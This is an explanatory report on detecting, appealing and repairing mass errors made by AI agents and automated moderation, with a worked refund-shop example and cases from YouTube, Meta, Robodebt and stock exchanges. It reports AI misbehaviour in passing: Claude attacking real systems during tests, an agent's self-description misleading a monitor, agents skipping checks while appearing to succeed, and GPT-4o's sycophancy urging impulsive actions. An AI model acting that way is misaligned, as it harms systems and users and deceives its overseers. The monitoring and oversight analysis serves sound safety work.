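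The right grouping also depends on what the organisation wants to fix. Anthropic counted the seven runs in which Claude attacked real systems as four incidents, because four of the runs involved the same test and the same target. An engineer fixing the misconfigured internet access could treat all four incidents as one group. But Anthropic assessed the behaviour in each incident separately because the models behaved differently, and one stopped when it realised its target was real. The shop's wrong refusals and wrong payments also share a cause but need different rules.

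Sources differ on how many cases to read from each group. In *LogPilot* (2025), which diagnoses faults in online services, an AI agent examines one request per group. *From Noisy Traces to Root Causes* (2026) sets a limit of five runs per faulty component. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends starting with the 20 most recent failed runs, then expanding towards 100 and sorting them into roughly five to ten classes. Reviewers should record the first failure that changed the course of each run and include apparent successes in which the agent skipped its checks.

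If 10% of the cases in a group have a different cause, a reviewer who checks five at random has a 59% chance of missing all of them, and one who checks 20 has a 12% chance. Reviewing one case per group is therefore not enough when the shop plans to apply one decision to 1,800 people.

### Estimating the error rate from a sample

The shop can estimate the size of the problem before it has a full list of errors. Suppose its team reads a random 400 of the 80,000 refund decisions and finds 20 wrong, or 5%. At 95% confidence, the margin of error is approximately:

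**margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)**

Here p is the share of wrong decisions in the sample and n is the number of files read. The margin is about 2.1 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 2.9% and 7.1%, or about 2,300 to 5,700 wrong decisions. Reading the files takes 67 hours, and halving the margin would take four times as long. The margin hardly depends on the total number of decisions, so 400 files would give almost the same margin for 8 million decisions.

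The estimate is good enough to plan the shop's staffing, but it doesn't show which customers the agent harmed. The team has identified 20 wrong decisions, and about 3,980 others are in files it hasn't read.

The margin also leaves out reviewers' mistakes. If they missed 10% of the wrong decisions and marked 2% of the right ones as wrong, they would report a true error rate of 5% as 6.4% on average, however many files they read.

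If eight of the 80,000 decisions did serious harm, a random sample of 400 would have only a 4% chance of including any of them. Stratified sampling can help if the shop knows where severe cases are likely to be. The shop divides the decisions into groups and reads more files from the higher-risk groups.

Suppose 800 of the requests involve home medical devices, such as blood-pressure monitors, which the shop sells as electronics. A simple random sample of 400 would include about four of them. If the team instead reads 200 requests about devices and 200 others, it might find 90 wrong decisions about devices (45%) and nine among the others (4.5%). The shop then weights each result by that stratum's share of all requests:

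**overall error rate = (1% × 45%) + (99% × 4.5%) = 4.9%**

Dividing the 99 errors by the 400 files would have given 25%, which is far too high. The estimate for devices is accurate to within about six percentage points. In exchange, the margin of error on the overall rate grows from 2.1 points to 2.8.

Where customers may be without a device they need, the team should read every case rather than rely on an estimate. The rerun would pick out about 360 wrong decisions about devices, which the team could read in 60 hours. A person should also decide cases that depend on something the log doesn't record, or in which the shop would take something away, for example by asking for money back. Rules are better suited to cases where recorded facts settle the answer and a mistake is easy to correct.

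### How well people review

Reviewers can read every file and still miss errors. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used the coding agent. In each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

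Anthropic published these figures to support its decision to have software make such checks by default. The testers were also working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, which may have made them less careful. But they were professionals who knew they were in a study, and they missed most of the commands.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Plans may deserve rejection more often, but they also contain more to judge than a single command does. A reviewer may therefore pay more attention to one rule covering 1,800 refunds than to 1,800 separate approval requests.

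*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval request showed the command but not how it would affect the files. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review under time pressure.

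*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) finds that sending more cases to tired reviewers can make the outcome less safe, though this result comes from modelling rather than a test on people. Anthropic data cited in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) suggest that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt agents more often.

Reducing the number of requests may not be enough to improve human review. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent that took 18 actions, seven of them outside its task. Some participants approved each action separately, while others first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action. The rules cut the average number of requests from 18.0 to 10.9,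 but the share of out-of-task actions that participants blocked was 20 percentage points lower with rules. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and most of the out-of-task actions that went through did so because they approved them when asked. The two designs differed in several ways, so Yan can't say which feature caused the gap.

People may also approve an action because they trust the system that recommends it, a tendency called automation bias. Approval rates don't measure this tendency, because reviewers may also approve actions when they are in a hurry. The shop could measure it by giving two groups of reviewers the same files, showing only one group the AI's recommendations, and deliberately making some of those recommendations wrong. The difference between the groups' error rates would show how much reviewers defer to the recommendations.

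Reviewers also disagree with one another, though this is easy to overlook when most decisions are right. If two people each marked a random 5% of files as wrong, they would still agree on 90.5% of them. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

**κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

Kappa is 0 when reviewers agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. If two reviewers each mark 5% of files as wrong and agree on 97% of all files, their kappa is 0.68.

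Three people in Yan's study labelled 120 software tools by what data they handled and whether they affected others. They agreed closely (kappa = 0.89), but they were classifying written descriptions rather than judging whether someone had been treated unfairly. Anthropic's researchers faced harder questions, such as what it means for a model to believe something, and sometimes disagreed about the answers and about what the evidence showed. The shop's rules should therefore depend on facts, such as whether the box was open, rather than on what the agent "thought". Before the shop applies a rule, two people could separately use it to decide the same 50 files. If they often disagree, the shop should rewrite the rule.

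### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer can read every decision and doesn't get tired. In Anthropic's experiment, automated checks blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), and the rate did not fall as sessions got longer. OpenAI tested a monitor that pauses an agent's session so the user can check it. When the company replayed a small set of earlier cases in which a model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions. OpenAI judged all the misses to be low severity, but the test covered only failures it already knew about.

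AI review can also protect privacy. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents covers more than 99.9% of their activity but passes only apparent problems to people. In one case, OpenAI found that the wording of a prompt had encouraged misbehaviour. Revising the prompt made similar incidents less frequent but did not end them.

An AI reviewer would still leave the shop's team with too much to read. If it flagged 89% of the 4,000 wrong decisions and 5% of the 76,000 right ones, people would have 7,360 files to read, which would take about 1,200 hours, and more than half of those decisions would be right. AI triage therefore works best alongside grouping. The AI reviewer sorts the flagged files and suggests causes, and people read a sample from each group.

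The main objection is that a reviewing model may share the agent's errors, since models often make the same mistakes. People and software can also miss the same cases. In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught about 15% of the dangerous commands that the automated check blocked, but only 6 of the 116 (5%) that it allowed. Adding their review to the automated check would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to only 89.6%.

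The agent's account of its own actions can also mislead an AI reviewer, as it misled Anthropic's monitor in the most serious case, the PyPI incident. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions in that incident, but about 50% when Anthropic removed the agent's stated reasoning and left the actions and their results.

Removing the agent's reasoning doesn't always help, though. In another incident, the monitor flagged nothing in the actions alone, and it would probably have missed the harm if the agent hadn't noticed and described it. The shop could run its AI reviewer once with the agent's reasoning and once without, and keep every case that either run flags. This would roughly double the cost and produce more false alarms.

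Human investigators can make the same mistake. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, partly because Claude had written that it was in a simulation. The company later reran the most serious case from points in the transcript, with edited evidence. Clearer signs that the systems were real did not meaningfully change what the model did unless they were unambiguous, in which case it stopped. Anthropic concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

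Reviewers therefore need evidence that doesn't come from the agent. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that human oversight works only if the person can "independently see into the loop". Pang and colleagues apply this to software releases by checking the running service, because a message accepting a new version doesn't prove that the version is running. The shop's reviewers should likewise get the delivery date from the courier and compare the decision with a policy document that someone has checked separately.

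People should also check some of the AI reviewer's work by deciding cases before they see its verdicts. These cases should include files it cleared as well as files it flagged. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* allows automated readers to rank the queue and propose causes, but requires a named person to sign any finding that affects the remedy or who is accountable.

Suppose the shop's team reads 300 cleared files blind. If the AI reviewer works as well as in the example above, the files will contain about two wrong decisions on average, too few to measure how many the reviewer misses. If the reviewer has been using the same faulty document as the agent, the files will contain about 14, and the team will have good reason to stop relying on the reviewer.

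## Appeals when one mistake affects many people

Some customers whom the refund agent wrongly refused will appeal before the shop has finished its own review. Each customer has to learn of the decision, find out how to appeal and do so before the deadline. A reviewer then upholds or reverses that one decision, and a reversal changes the outcome only for that customer. YouTube handles removed videos this way. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, the uploader has 30 days to appeal, and a senior reviewer who did not make the original decision checks the video.

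### The people who don't appeal

Suppose one fault wrongs 4,000 people, 5% of them appeal, and 90% of those who appeal win. The number put right is:

**people put right = people wronged × share who appeal × share of appeals that succeed**

If 5% of the 4,000 people appeal and 90% of those appeals succeed, 180 people get a remedy. The other 3,820 get none, including 3,800 who never appealed. More accurate reviewers could help at most 20 more people, because only 200 appealed. For half of the 4,000 to get a remedy at the same success rate, about 56% would have to appeal.

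The refund shop would do worse. Nobody would appeal the 1,800 wrong payments caused by the faulty document. The 1,800 customers wrongly refused a refund because of it would file 90 appeals and win 81.

A customer who lost $800 will probably try harder to appeal than one who lost $15, so the people who appeal are not a random sample. The shop therefore can't assume that the success rate among appeals equals the error rate among all its decisions.

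### YouTube's removals in 2020

YouTube normally uses software to flag videos and people to judge them. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) describes two options the company had when the pandemic sent many of its reviewers home in 2020. It could remove only the videos the remaining reviewers had time to check, or let software remove many videos without human review and accept more mistakes. It chose the second option. In the table, the counts come from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* and the success rates from YouTube.

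| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 5.6 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Appeals as a share of removals | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| Appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Videos reinstated | about 40,000 | 161,000 |

The success rate of appeals doubled, which suggests that the software was making more mistakes, but uploaders were no more likely to appeal. The 161,000 reinstated videos were 1.4% of those removed. If 10% of the 11.1 million removals that nobody appealed were mistakes, YouTube wrongly left about 1.1 million videos down, about seven times as many as it reinstated.

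That 10% is only an assumption, and it may be far too high. Many uploaders know they broke the rules, so they don't appeal. Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) reports that 3.2 million of the removed videos broke the rules on spam. But 42% of the removed videos had no views, and someone whose harmless video had no audience would have little reason to appeal.

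YouTube limited the harm in advance by mostly not issuing strikes, which count against an uploader's channel, for videos that software had removed without human review. It also put extra resources into appeals. Its account of the quarter, however, doesn't describe any search for wrongly removed videos whose owners had not appealed. YouTube could have started with violent extremism and child safety, where it had deliberately accepted lower accuracy and removals had more than tripled. Checking a random sample of the unappealed removals in those areas would have shown roughly how many were wrong.

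In a later quarter covered by Google's report, uploaders appealed about 5.1% of 9.5 million removals, and the number of videos YouTube reinstated was about 15% of the number appealed. On its own, the lower success rate could mean that YouTube was removing videos more accurately, more people were appealing without good grounds, or reviewers had become stricter.

### One wrong entry in an image bank

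In September 2020, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon that turned the national police crest into a picture of officers beating someone on the ground. Meta, Facebook's owner, keeps banks of images that its reviewers have judged to break the rules. Software converts each image into a string of data called a hash, then searches posts for matches. A reviewer mistakenly put the cartoon into a bank for criminal organisations, and the software removed the post in January 2022.

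The software also removed other copies of the cartoon. Users appealed 215 of these removals and won 210 (98%), according to *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), a decision by the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its handling of content. Each successful appeal restored one post, but the image stayed in the bank, where it could cause more removals.

Meta had two safeguards against this. Two reviewers are supposed to agree before an image enters this kind of bank, but the cartoon got in anyway. The second safeguard flags banked images with many successful appeals, and it alerted Meta's engineers around the time of the removal. A month later, when the Board raised the case, Meta had still not reviewed the image or taken it out of the bank. The Board could not establish whether the engineers had told the people responsible for reviewing the image.

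The user who took the case to the Board had already appealed to Meta, which upheld the removal under a different rule, on inciting violence. Meta later accepted that both decisions were wrong. Reviewing a single post again can therefore repeat a mistake under a new justification. After the Board selected the case, Meta reversed all the remaining removals and the penalties it had imposed on users' accounts.

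Meta told the Board how many posts the software had removed but barred it from publishing the number. Outsiders therefore can't calculate what share of the affected users appealed, though they know that 98% of the appeals succeeded.

The Board recommended that Meta recheck banked images whose removals users often appeal successfully, limit the time this takes, and publish error rates. Meta replied in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* that it expected more teams to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker". When a small number of appeals succeed and they make up a large enough share of the total, the circuit breaker pauses the group of matching posts so that staff can review the image again. For some banks, teams already picked out images with many appeals within 48 hours. Staff also move harmless images into an "ignore" bank, which protects them from later removal.

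Meta refused to publish the error rate for mistaken bank entries, arguing that the figures could mislead because a later step may correct an earlier error. In the cartoon case, however, the later steps had left the image in the bank.

### Meta's account suspensions in 2025

In June 2025, Meta acknowledged that a "technical error" had wrongly suspended some Facebook Groups. Meta had accused one of them, a group of more than 680,000 people who shared memes about bugs, of breaking its rules on "dangerous organizations or individuals", according to the BBC's *Meta admits wrongly suspending Facebook Groups but denies wider problem*. Meta restored the group and later told Social Media Today that it had resolved the error. Many people were also complaining about bans on their personal accounts, but Meta denied there was a wider problem.

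Meta conceded more in South Korea, where thousands of suspensions had angered politicians. *Meta admits possible AI overreach in South Korean account bans* (Lee, 2025) reports that the company admitted its AI moderation tools might have been too aggressive. By mid-July, Meta Korea had acknowledged a technical error and promised to send cases to headquarters for urgent review, but users were still locked out (Moon, 2025, *Meta faces backlash in South Korea over mysterious account bans*). South Korea's media regulator opened an investigation the following February, according to *S. Korea launches probe on Instagram's deactivation of accounts in 2025* (IANS, 2026).

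More than 500 people contacted the BBC about bans, and its August report, *Angry, confused and worried about police*, found that Meta often reversed a ban after the BBC asked about it. One woman, whom Meta had accused of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation, got her account back about seven hours after the BBC raised her case. A former teacher who faced the same accusation spent a month appealing, and the BBC understands that a human moderator then confirmed the ban. Meta restored his account in late July with an apology, but banned him again within hours of the BBC's questions. A restored account may be banned again if whatever flagged it is still in place.

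These stories suggest that appeals favour people who can get outside help. If a company corrects a case because a journalist called, customers with the same problem who haven't reached a journalist stay banned. The stories don't show how many bans were wrong, because people who broke the rules can complain too, and the BBC had not independently verified the claims it reported in June.

Complaints continued in 2026. The Oversight Board received more than 750 eligible public comments on its first review of a permanent ban, *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026). Many commenters said they never got an explanation, could not appeal, or had appeals that seemed to be rejected automatically. In March, Meta (2026) announced that people would keep playing "a key role" in appeals against account bans. In September, Karadeglija (2026) reported in *Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to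 a human* that a Toronto woman who had lost 20 years of memories on Facebook could reach only AI chatbots.

In The Next Web's *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (2026), a Meta spokesman said that the company's new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff, and that older tools had banned the five accounts a newspaper had asked about. Fewer mistakes on average would be an improvement, but appeals would still work badly for mistakes that came thousands at a time.

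A later fault shows that Meta can correct a group of mistakes without waiting for appeals. Focus Taiwan's *90 percent of suspended social media accounts restored* (2026) reports that on 14 June 2026 a new age check mistook users for children under 13 and suspended between 3,000 and 4,000 accounts in Taiwan. After the government intervened, Meta promised to find and restore the affected accounts itself. By Wednesday afternoon it had restored nearly 90% of them, whereas appeals corrected only 4.5% in the example of 4,000 people. This fault was probably easier to trace than most, because all the suspensions came from one check. Prominent users still had an advantage, because the government gave Meta a list of nearly 100 accounts to restore by 6 pm that day, mostly belonging to media organisations and public figures.

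### Tribunal rulings against Robodebt

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government kept averaging incomes even though the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled against it hundreds of times. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business's report on the Royal Commission. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people.

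The tribunal began issuing its rulings in 2016, as the minister told Parliament in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. The commission identified at least 424 of them, about one for every 1,000 people in the scheme.

The appeals process also helped keep the problem hidden. The government did not challenge the rulings at the tribunal's second tier, where the cases would have become public. The Canberra Times quotes the commission's finding that this "shielded" the Department of Social Services from bad publicity. A person deciding whether to contest a debt in 2017 could not easily learn that others had already won on the same point.

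The averaging stopped only after pressure from outside the tribunal. The Federal Court found the method unlawful in 2019, according to SBS, and the government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement with victims in 2020. The commission's 57 recommendations included a system for bringing significant tribunal rulings to the department's attention and another for publishing them. Alerting the department would help when officials haven't noticed a pattern. Publication matters more when they have noticed it but would rather not act, because it lets lawyers, journalists and other appellants see the pattern too.

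### Using successful appeals as an alarm

The refund shop can get much more from its appeals if it treats each successful one as evidence about other cases:

1. Record which rule, policy document and model version produced each decision that a customer appeals.
2. Raise an alarm when customers win unusually many appeals against the same rule.
3. Suspend the rule, find out why it is producing wrong decisions, and correct the source.
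4. Search the logs for every decision with the same fault and reopen it, whether or not the customer complained.
5. Keep tracking the share of appeals that succeed, called the reversal rate, for each rule and model version.

A few appeals are enough to trigger the alarm. Suppose customers normally win 20% of their appeals, but win five of the first six against the rule on returning electronics. At the normal rate, they would win at least five of six only about once in 600 times. If the fault means customers should win 90% of these appeals, they would win at least five of the first six about 89% of the time. If the 90 appeals from wrongly refused customers arrive evenly over a month, the shop has its first six after two days, and the review team can read them in an hour.

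Requiring a minimum number of appeals keeps the shop from suspending a rule whenever the first appeal against it succeeds. If the shop watched 50 rules and checked the first six appeals against each, it would still have about an 8% chance of at least one false alarm. It could accept that chance because an extra look at one rule takes little effort.

An overall reversal rate can hide the fault. Suppose the shop normally receives 1,000 appeals a month and customers win 200. If the fault adds 90 appeals about electronics returns and customers win 81 of them, the overall rate rises from 20% to about 26%, which staff could mistake for normal variation. But if only ten of the usual appeals concern electronics returns, the reversal rate for that rule rises from 20% to 83%. Staff can then compare model versions. If the rate is equally high for the old and new models, the model is probably not the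 cause, and staff should check the document first.

A low reversal rate can be misleading too. If the people deciding appeals use the same faulty document as the agent, they will reject all 90, and the reversal rate for electronics returns will fall to 2%, making the agent look unusually accurate. The shop should also track the number of appeals against each rule, which in this case would have risen tenfold.

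Customers' appeals can point to the cause. A message such as "I returned it unopened after 12 days and your website allows 30" nearly identifies the fault. Customers can write that only if the refusal gave a reason and the appeal form has room for an answer. The Oversight Board's *Board Upholds Ban in First Accounts Case* lists both among its principles for account bans, along with telling users what part automation played. Several people banned by Instagram told the BBC they never learned which post had caused the ban, so they could only insist that they had done nothing wrong.

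When the shop reopens matching cases, it should include appeals it has already rejected and those that arrived after the deadline. The Colombian user's appeal would have been among those already rejected. Customers who accepted a refusal because they trusted the shop should not lose their refund for missing a deadline they had no reason to care about.

### Human decisions and group corrections

Article 20 of the European Union's Digital Services Act gives users of online platforms a right to complain about decisions such as removing a post or suspending an account. Platforms must accept complaints free of charge for at least six months and reverse wrong decisions without undue delay. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions on complaints, and platforms can't fully automate them. Most small companies are exempt. The article also wouldn't apply to the refund shop, since refusing a refund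 on its own goods isn't a decision about a user's content or account.

The rule addresses a common grievance about Meta, that software bans people and then rejects their appeals. It still lets software sort complaints and suggest answers. It is less clear about how much the supervising person has to do, and someone who approves hundreds of suggested answers an hour would add little scrutiny.

Human involvement can't guarantee a correct answer either. If the BBC's information is right, a person rejected the former teacher's appeal. Article 20 also relies on complaints, so it doesn't help people who never complain. Another part of the Act requires platforms to publish how many complaints they receive and how often they reverse decisions, but platform-wide figures could hide a faulty rule, as the shop's overall reversal rate does.

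Individual hearings let people raise unrecorded facts that a group correction would miss, but they are slow. The shop's team would need 300 hours, or more than seven working weeks, to read all 1,800 wrong refusals, while software could pay the customers in minutes. If 3% of those payments were mistakes, the shop would overpay 54 customers so that the other 1,746 did not have to wait.

When a correction benefits customers, it makes sense for the shop to correct the whole group first and then hold hearings for anyone who thinks the answer is still wrong. Meta did something similar in Taiwan, where it left its normal appeals open for users whose accounts it had not yet restored. When a correction would take something away from customers, the hearing should come first. Article 20 does not seem to prevent a platform from restoring posts or accounts in bulk before their owners complain. If someone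 has already complained, a qualified person could approve the rule for the group and check whether the complaint raises anything the rule doesn't cover.

Correcting a whole group of decisions at once is riskier when the corrections affect someone else. In the Oversight Board's 2026 case, the banned account had posted pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face, and Meta dealt with those threats only after she complained through Meta employees she knew. If Meta restored every account that one faulty tool had banned, it could bring back people who had made real threats. It would need to limit bulk restoration to accounts whose bans depended entirely on the fault, and have people review the rest.

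## Undoing or compensating for the actions

Restoring the software, restoring the data and repairing the effects on people are separate jobs. Restoring the correct policy document stops the refund agent from repeating its mistake, but the shop's records still contain 3,600 wrong decisions, and the customers still have too much or too little money.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April, which quickly reduced the problem. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

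By the time OpenAI restored the old model, users had held several days of conversations with the faulty one. If someone had left a job or quarrelled with a relative on its advice, restoring the old model didn't undo that. In its account, OpenAI promises better testing before future releases but doesn't mention any effort to find people who had received harmful advice. An agent that pays money or deletes records leaves more to repair than this model, which only produced text.

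### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

An action is reversible if the shop can restore exactly what was there before. It is compensable if a further action, called a compensating action, can offset it at an acceptable cost. Otherwise it is irreversible.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever is undoing the action must already have the authority to write that state back, and no outsider may have seen the change or acted on it. By these conditions, the shop's agent takes actions of every kind:

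| Agent's action | Class | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Writes a draft reply that nobody has read | Reversible | Delete the draft |
| Wrongly refuses a refund | Compensable | Pay the refund, plus something for the delay |
| Wrongly pays a refund | Compensable if the customer can repay | Ask for the money or accept the loss |
| Emails one customer's address to another | Irreversible | Tell both customers |

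The Partnership on AI counts all payments as irreversible, which is a sensible default when a company is deciding what to check in advance. After a failure, the company needs to know which payments it can realistically recover. *Revisable by Design* (2026) also treats an action as irreversible if undoing it would cost too much, so a $5 overpayment may be irreversible in practice even if a $500 one is worth recovering.

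Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 that change something, they labelled 115 (57%) irreversible and only 31 (15%) fully restorable. These labels are drafts, and when Sufi reviewed 148 tools with help from an AI model, only 75 ratings matched them. Most of the other ratings were more cautious than the drafts.

A tool's name doesn't always show which class it belongs to. In the same study, reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. The shop should test each undo on its own systems before relying on it.

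### Snapshots, append-only logs and delayed commitment

A snapshot is a copy of data at one moment. Restoring one is quick but discards every change made since. If the shop restored its refund database to the moment before the faulty upload, it would lose 76,000 correct decisions along with the 4,000 wrong ones. The bank would still have paid the refunds, so the shop's records would no longer match its bank account.

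Waghmare and Sufi tested ways to undo an agent's change to a file that someone else had since edited. Restoring the whole file erased the later edit in all eight tests. A second method compared the versions and removed only the agent's change. This worked in the four tests where the edits were in separate paragraphs. In the other four, both edits were on the same line, and the method left them for a person to resolve.

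An append-only log avoids the problem by never overwriting anything. As Vanlightly explains in *Remediation*, the software corrects a mistake by adding an entry that withdraws the old one. The shop's log might show a refusal on Monday and "refusal withdrawn, policy error" on Thursday, with every other customer's entries untouched. However, each program that reads the log has to account for the correction, or it will keep acting on Monday's entry.

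Delayed commitment means holding an action back until someone or something has checked it. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes an agent's file changes on a private copy and holds emails and other outside actions in an outbox. The system checks the whole task before it releases anything. It caught all 45 test tasks that would have broken a rule before release, while checks modelled on existing defences caught 14. Discarding a rejected task's changes typically took about four milliseconds. Once an email has left the outbox, though, the system can only record it and help to compensate for it.

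Even if such a check relied on the faulty document, holding decisions back would help the shop by giving the sampling checks time to detect the errors. With the more sensitive CUSUM alarm and two 30-minute steps to respond, the shop stops the agent about 2 hours and 20 minutes after the upload, when the document has caused about 1,050 errors. If every payment and refusal waits two hours in an outbox, only those from the first 20 minutes have gone out, including about 150 of the errors. The shop can delete the rest before customers see them, but every customer waits two hours longer for an answer.

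### Sagas

Databases usually protect related changes by grouping them into a transaction, which either completes in full or leaves no trace. This works badly for tasks that last hours, because the transaction can block other work on the same data until it ends. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed splitting a long task into a series of short transactions, each with a compensating transaction that the system can run if the whole task doesn't finish. For a refund, the pairs might be:

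| Step | Compensating step |
|---|---|
| 1. Mark the order as refunded | Remove the mark |
| 2. Cancel the product's extended warranty | Reinstate the warranty |
| 3. Pay the customer | Recover the payment |
| 4. Email a confirmation | Email a correction |

If the bank rejects the payment at step 3, the software reinstates the warranty and then removes the mark. It undoes the steps in reverse order because later steps can depend on earlier ones. For example, if the shop reversed all four steps after they had finished and removed the mark first, another copy of the agent could see an order with no refund and pay the customer again.

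The order of the original steps also affects how much has to be undone. Payment and email come last here because they are the hardest to take back, so if an earlier step fails, only the shop's own records need repair.

Compensating steps can also fail or run twice. Suppose the shop's software is paying the 1,800 customers whom the agent wrongly refused, at an average of $40 each. If it crashes after 900 payments and restarts from the top of the list, it pays those 900 customers twice, which costs the shop an extra $36,000.

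Golem, which makes software for long-running tasks, advises programmers in its documentation to make compensating steps idempotent, meaning that running one twice has the same effect as running it once. For payments, giving each refund a unique reference would do this, because it stops a retry from sending the refund twice. In its own records, a shop can set the amount owed to $0 instead of subtracting $40, since repeating the subtraction would change the balance again.

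### When others have built on the wrong result

Undoing an action gets harder once people or other agents have used its result. In another of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent saved a change to a shared project, and then a colleague saved one. The undo command, which was supposed to step the project back by one version, removed the colleague's version and left the agent's in place.

The shop can guard against this with a conditional undo, which changes a record only if it still holds the value that the agent wrote. When Waghmare and Sufi tried this on a database record that someone had since changed, the undo left the later value in place. A person then has to decide what the record should contain.

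Actions are even harder to undo when several agents work at once. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) lists this as an open problem, because undoing one agent's actions may require changes to what the others have done. If the refund agent wrongly marks a customer as a fraudster and the support agent then closes the customer's account, removing the mark doesn't reopen the account. After listing the runs that read the mark, the shop has to reverse their consequences, starting with the latest.

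Some consequences occur outside any database. A customer who was wrongly refunded for opened headphones has sent them back, and the warehouse may have resold them at a discount. If it has, the shop can't undo the refund and return the headphones without taking them from the new buyer.

### Putting the refunds right

The 1,800 customers whom the agent wrongly refused are the easier group. At $40 each, the shop owes them $72,000, which it would have paid if the document had been correct. Another $5 each for the delay would cost $9,000. The shop should judge each claim as it stood when the customer first asked. Someone who opened the product after the shop refused to take it back shouldn't lose the refund for that reason.

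A refund doesn't fully compensate everyone in this group. A customer may have paid overdraft fees or gone without a blood-pressure monitor for two weeks. When the shop refunds the group, it could invite customers to report any further losses.

The wrongly paid customers received another $72,000 between them. Whether to ask for it back depends on how much the shop would recover:

**expected gain = share who repay × (refund − value of the goods − postage) − cost of asking**

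The formula subtracts the value of the goods because a customer who repays the refund is entitled to get them back. Suppose 30% of customers would repay, the opened goods are worth $15 to the shop and return postage costs $6. Asking each customer costs $5 in staff time, plus $5 in expected lost business from customers who resent it. For a $40 refund, the expected gain is 0.3 × (40 − 15 − 6) − 10 = −$4.30, a loss on each customer asked. Asking all 1,800 would leave the shop about $7,700 worse off than doing nothing.

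For an $800 camera worth $500 second-hand, with $20 postage, the same calculation gives a gain of $74. On these assumptions, asking is worthwhile when the refund exceeds the value of the goods plus postage by more than about $33.

The formula includes only the shop's money. A customer who relied on the refund may have spent it on rent, and a sudden demand for $800 could harm them more than the original error harmed the shop. The shop should ask about hardship when it hears the customer's side, and offer instalments or drop the claim where necessary. The law may also limit what the shop can recover. English law, for example, gives some protection to people who have spent a mistaken payment in good faith.

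Even if the shop lets customers keep the money, it should mark those 1,800 decisions as wrong. Otherwise, staff might use them as examples of correct refunds when they test a new version of the agent.

### Cancelled trades in 2010 and 2012

Stock exchanges have had to decide when a party may take back a mistake. After the flash crash of 6 May 2010, they cancelled trades at prices 60% or more away from those just before the crash, so a person who had sold a $40 share for $15 got it back, but one who had sold for $17 did not.

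Many losses were therefore never reversed. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that about 2 billion shares changed hands in the worst 20 minutes, more than 98% of them within 10% of their earlier price. The rest could still be up to 40 million shares, and a seller who got half the usual price had no remedy under the 60% rule.

The exchanges had chosen 60% after the event, which added to the confusion. The SEC's *Order Granting Approval of Proposed Rule Change Relating to Clearly Erroneous Transactions* (2010) replaced much of this discretion with fixed thresholds:

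| Event | How far from the reference price a trade must be |
|---|---|
| A single-stock trading pause | 10% for shares up to $25, 5% up to $50, 3% above that |
| 5 to 19 stocks, with no pause in force | 10% |
| 20 or more stocks, with no pause in force | 30% |

Knight Capital's failure in August 2012 tested the new rules. The Los Angeles Times' *Glitch prompts NYSE to cancel some trades in six firms’ shares* (2012) reports that the New York Stock Exchange found irregular trading in 148 stocks. The exchange cancelled trades in only six, where prices had moved at least 30% from the opening price, and let trades in the other 142 stand.

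Knight had wanted more of its trades cancelled, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Better Markets' *Please Tell the Regulators* (2012), but the SEC refused to go beyond the rules. Knight bore the whole loss. Its shareholders lost 70% of their equity, and a group of other firms rescued the company. In Financial Planning's *Schapiro*, the SEC's chair at the time says there was no good reason to "socialize the losses" from Knight's mistake. Two years earlier, Knight had told the SEC that it preferred general principles to numerical thresholds.

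One argument for cancelling more of Knight's trades is that some traders profited only because its software was broken, so they would have lost just a windfall. Another is that Knight's loss threatened a company that handled a large share of American trading.

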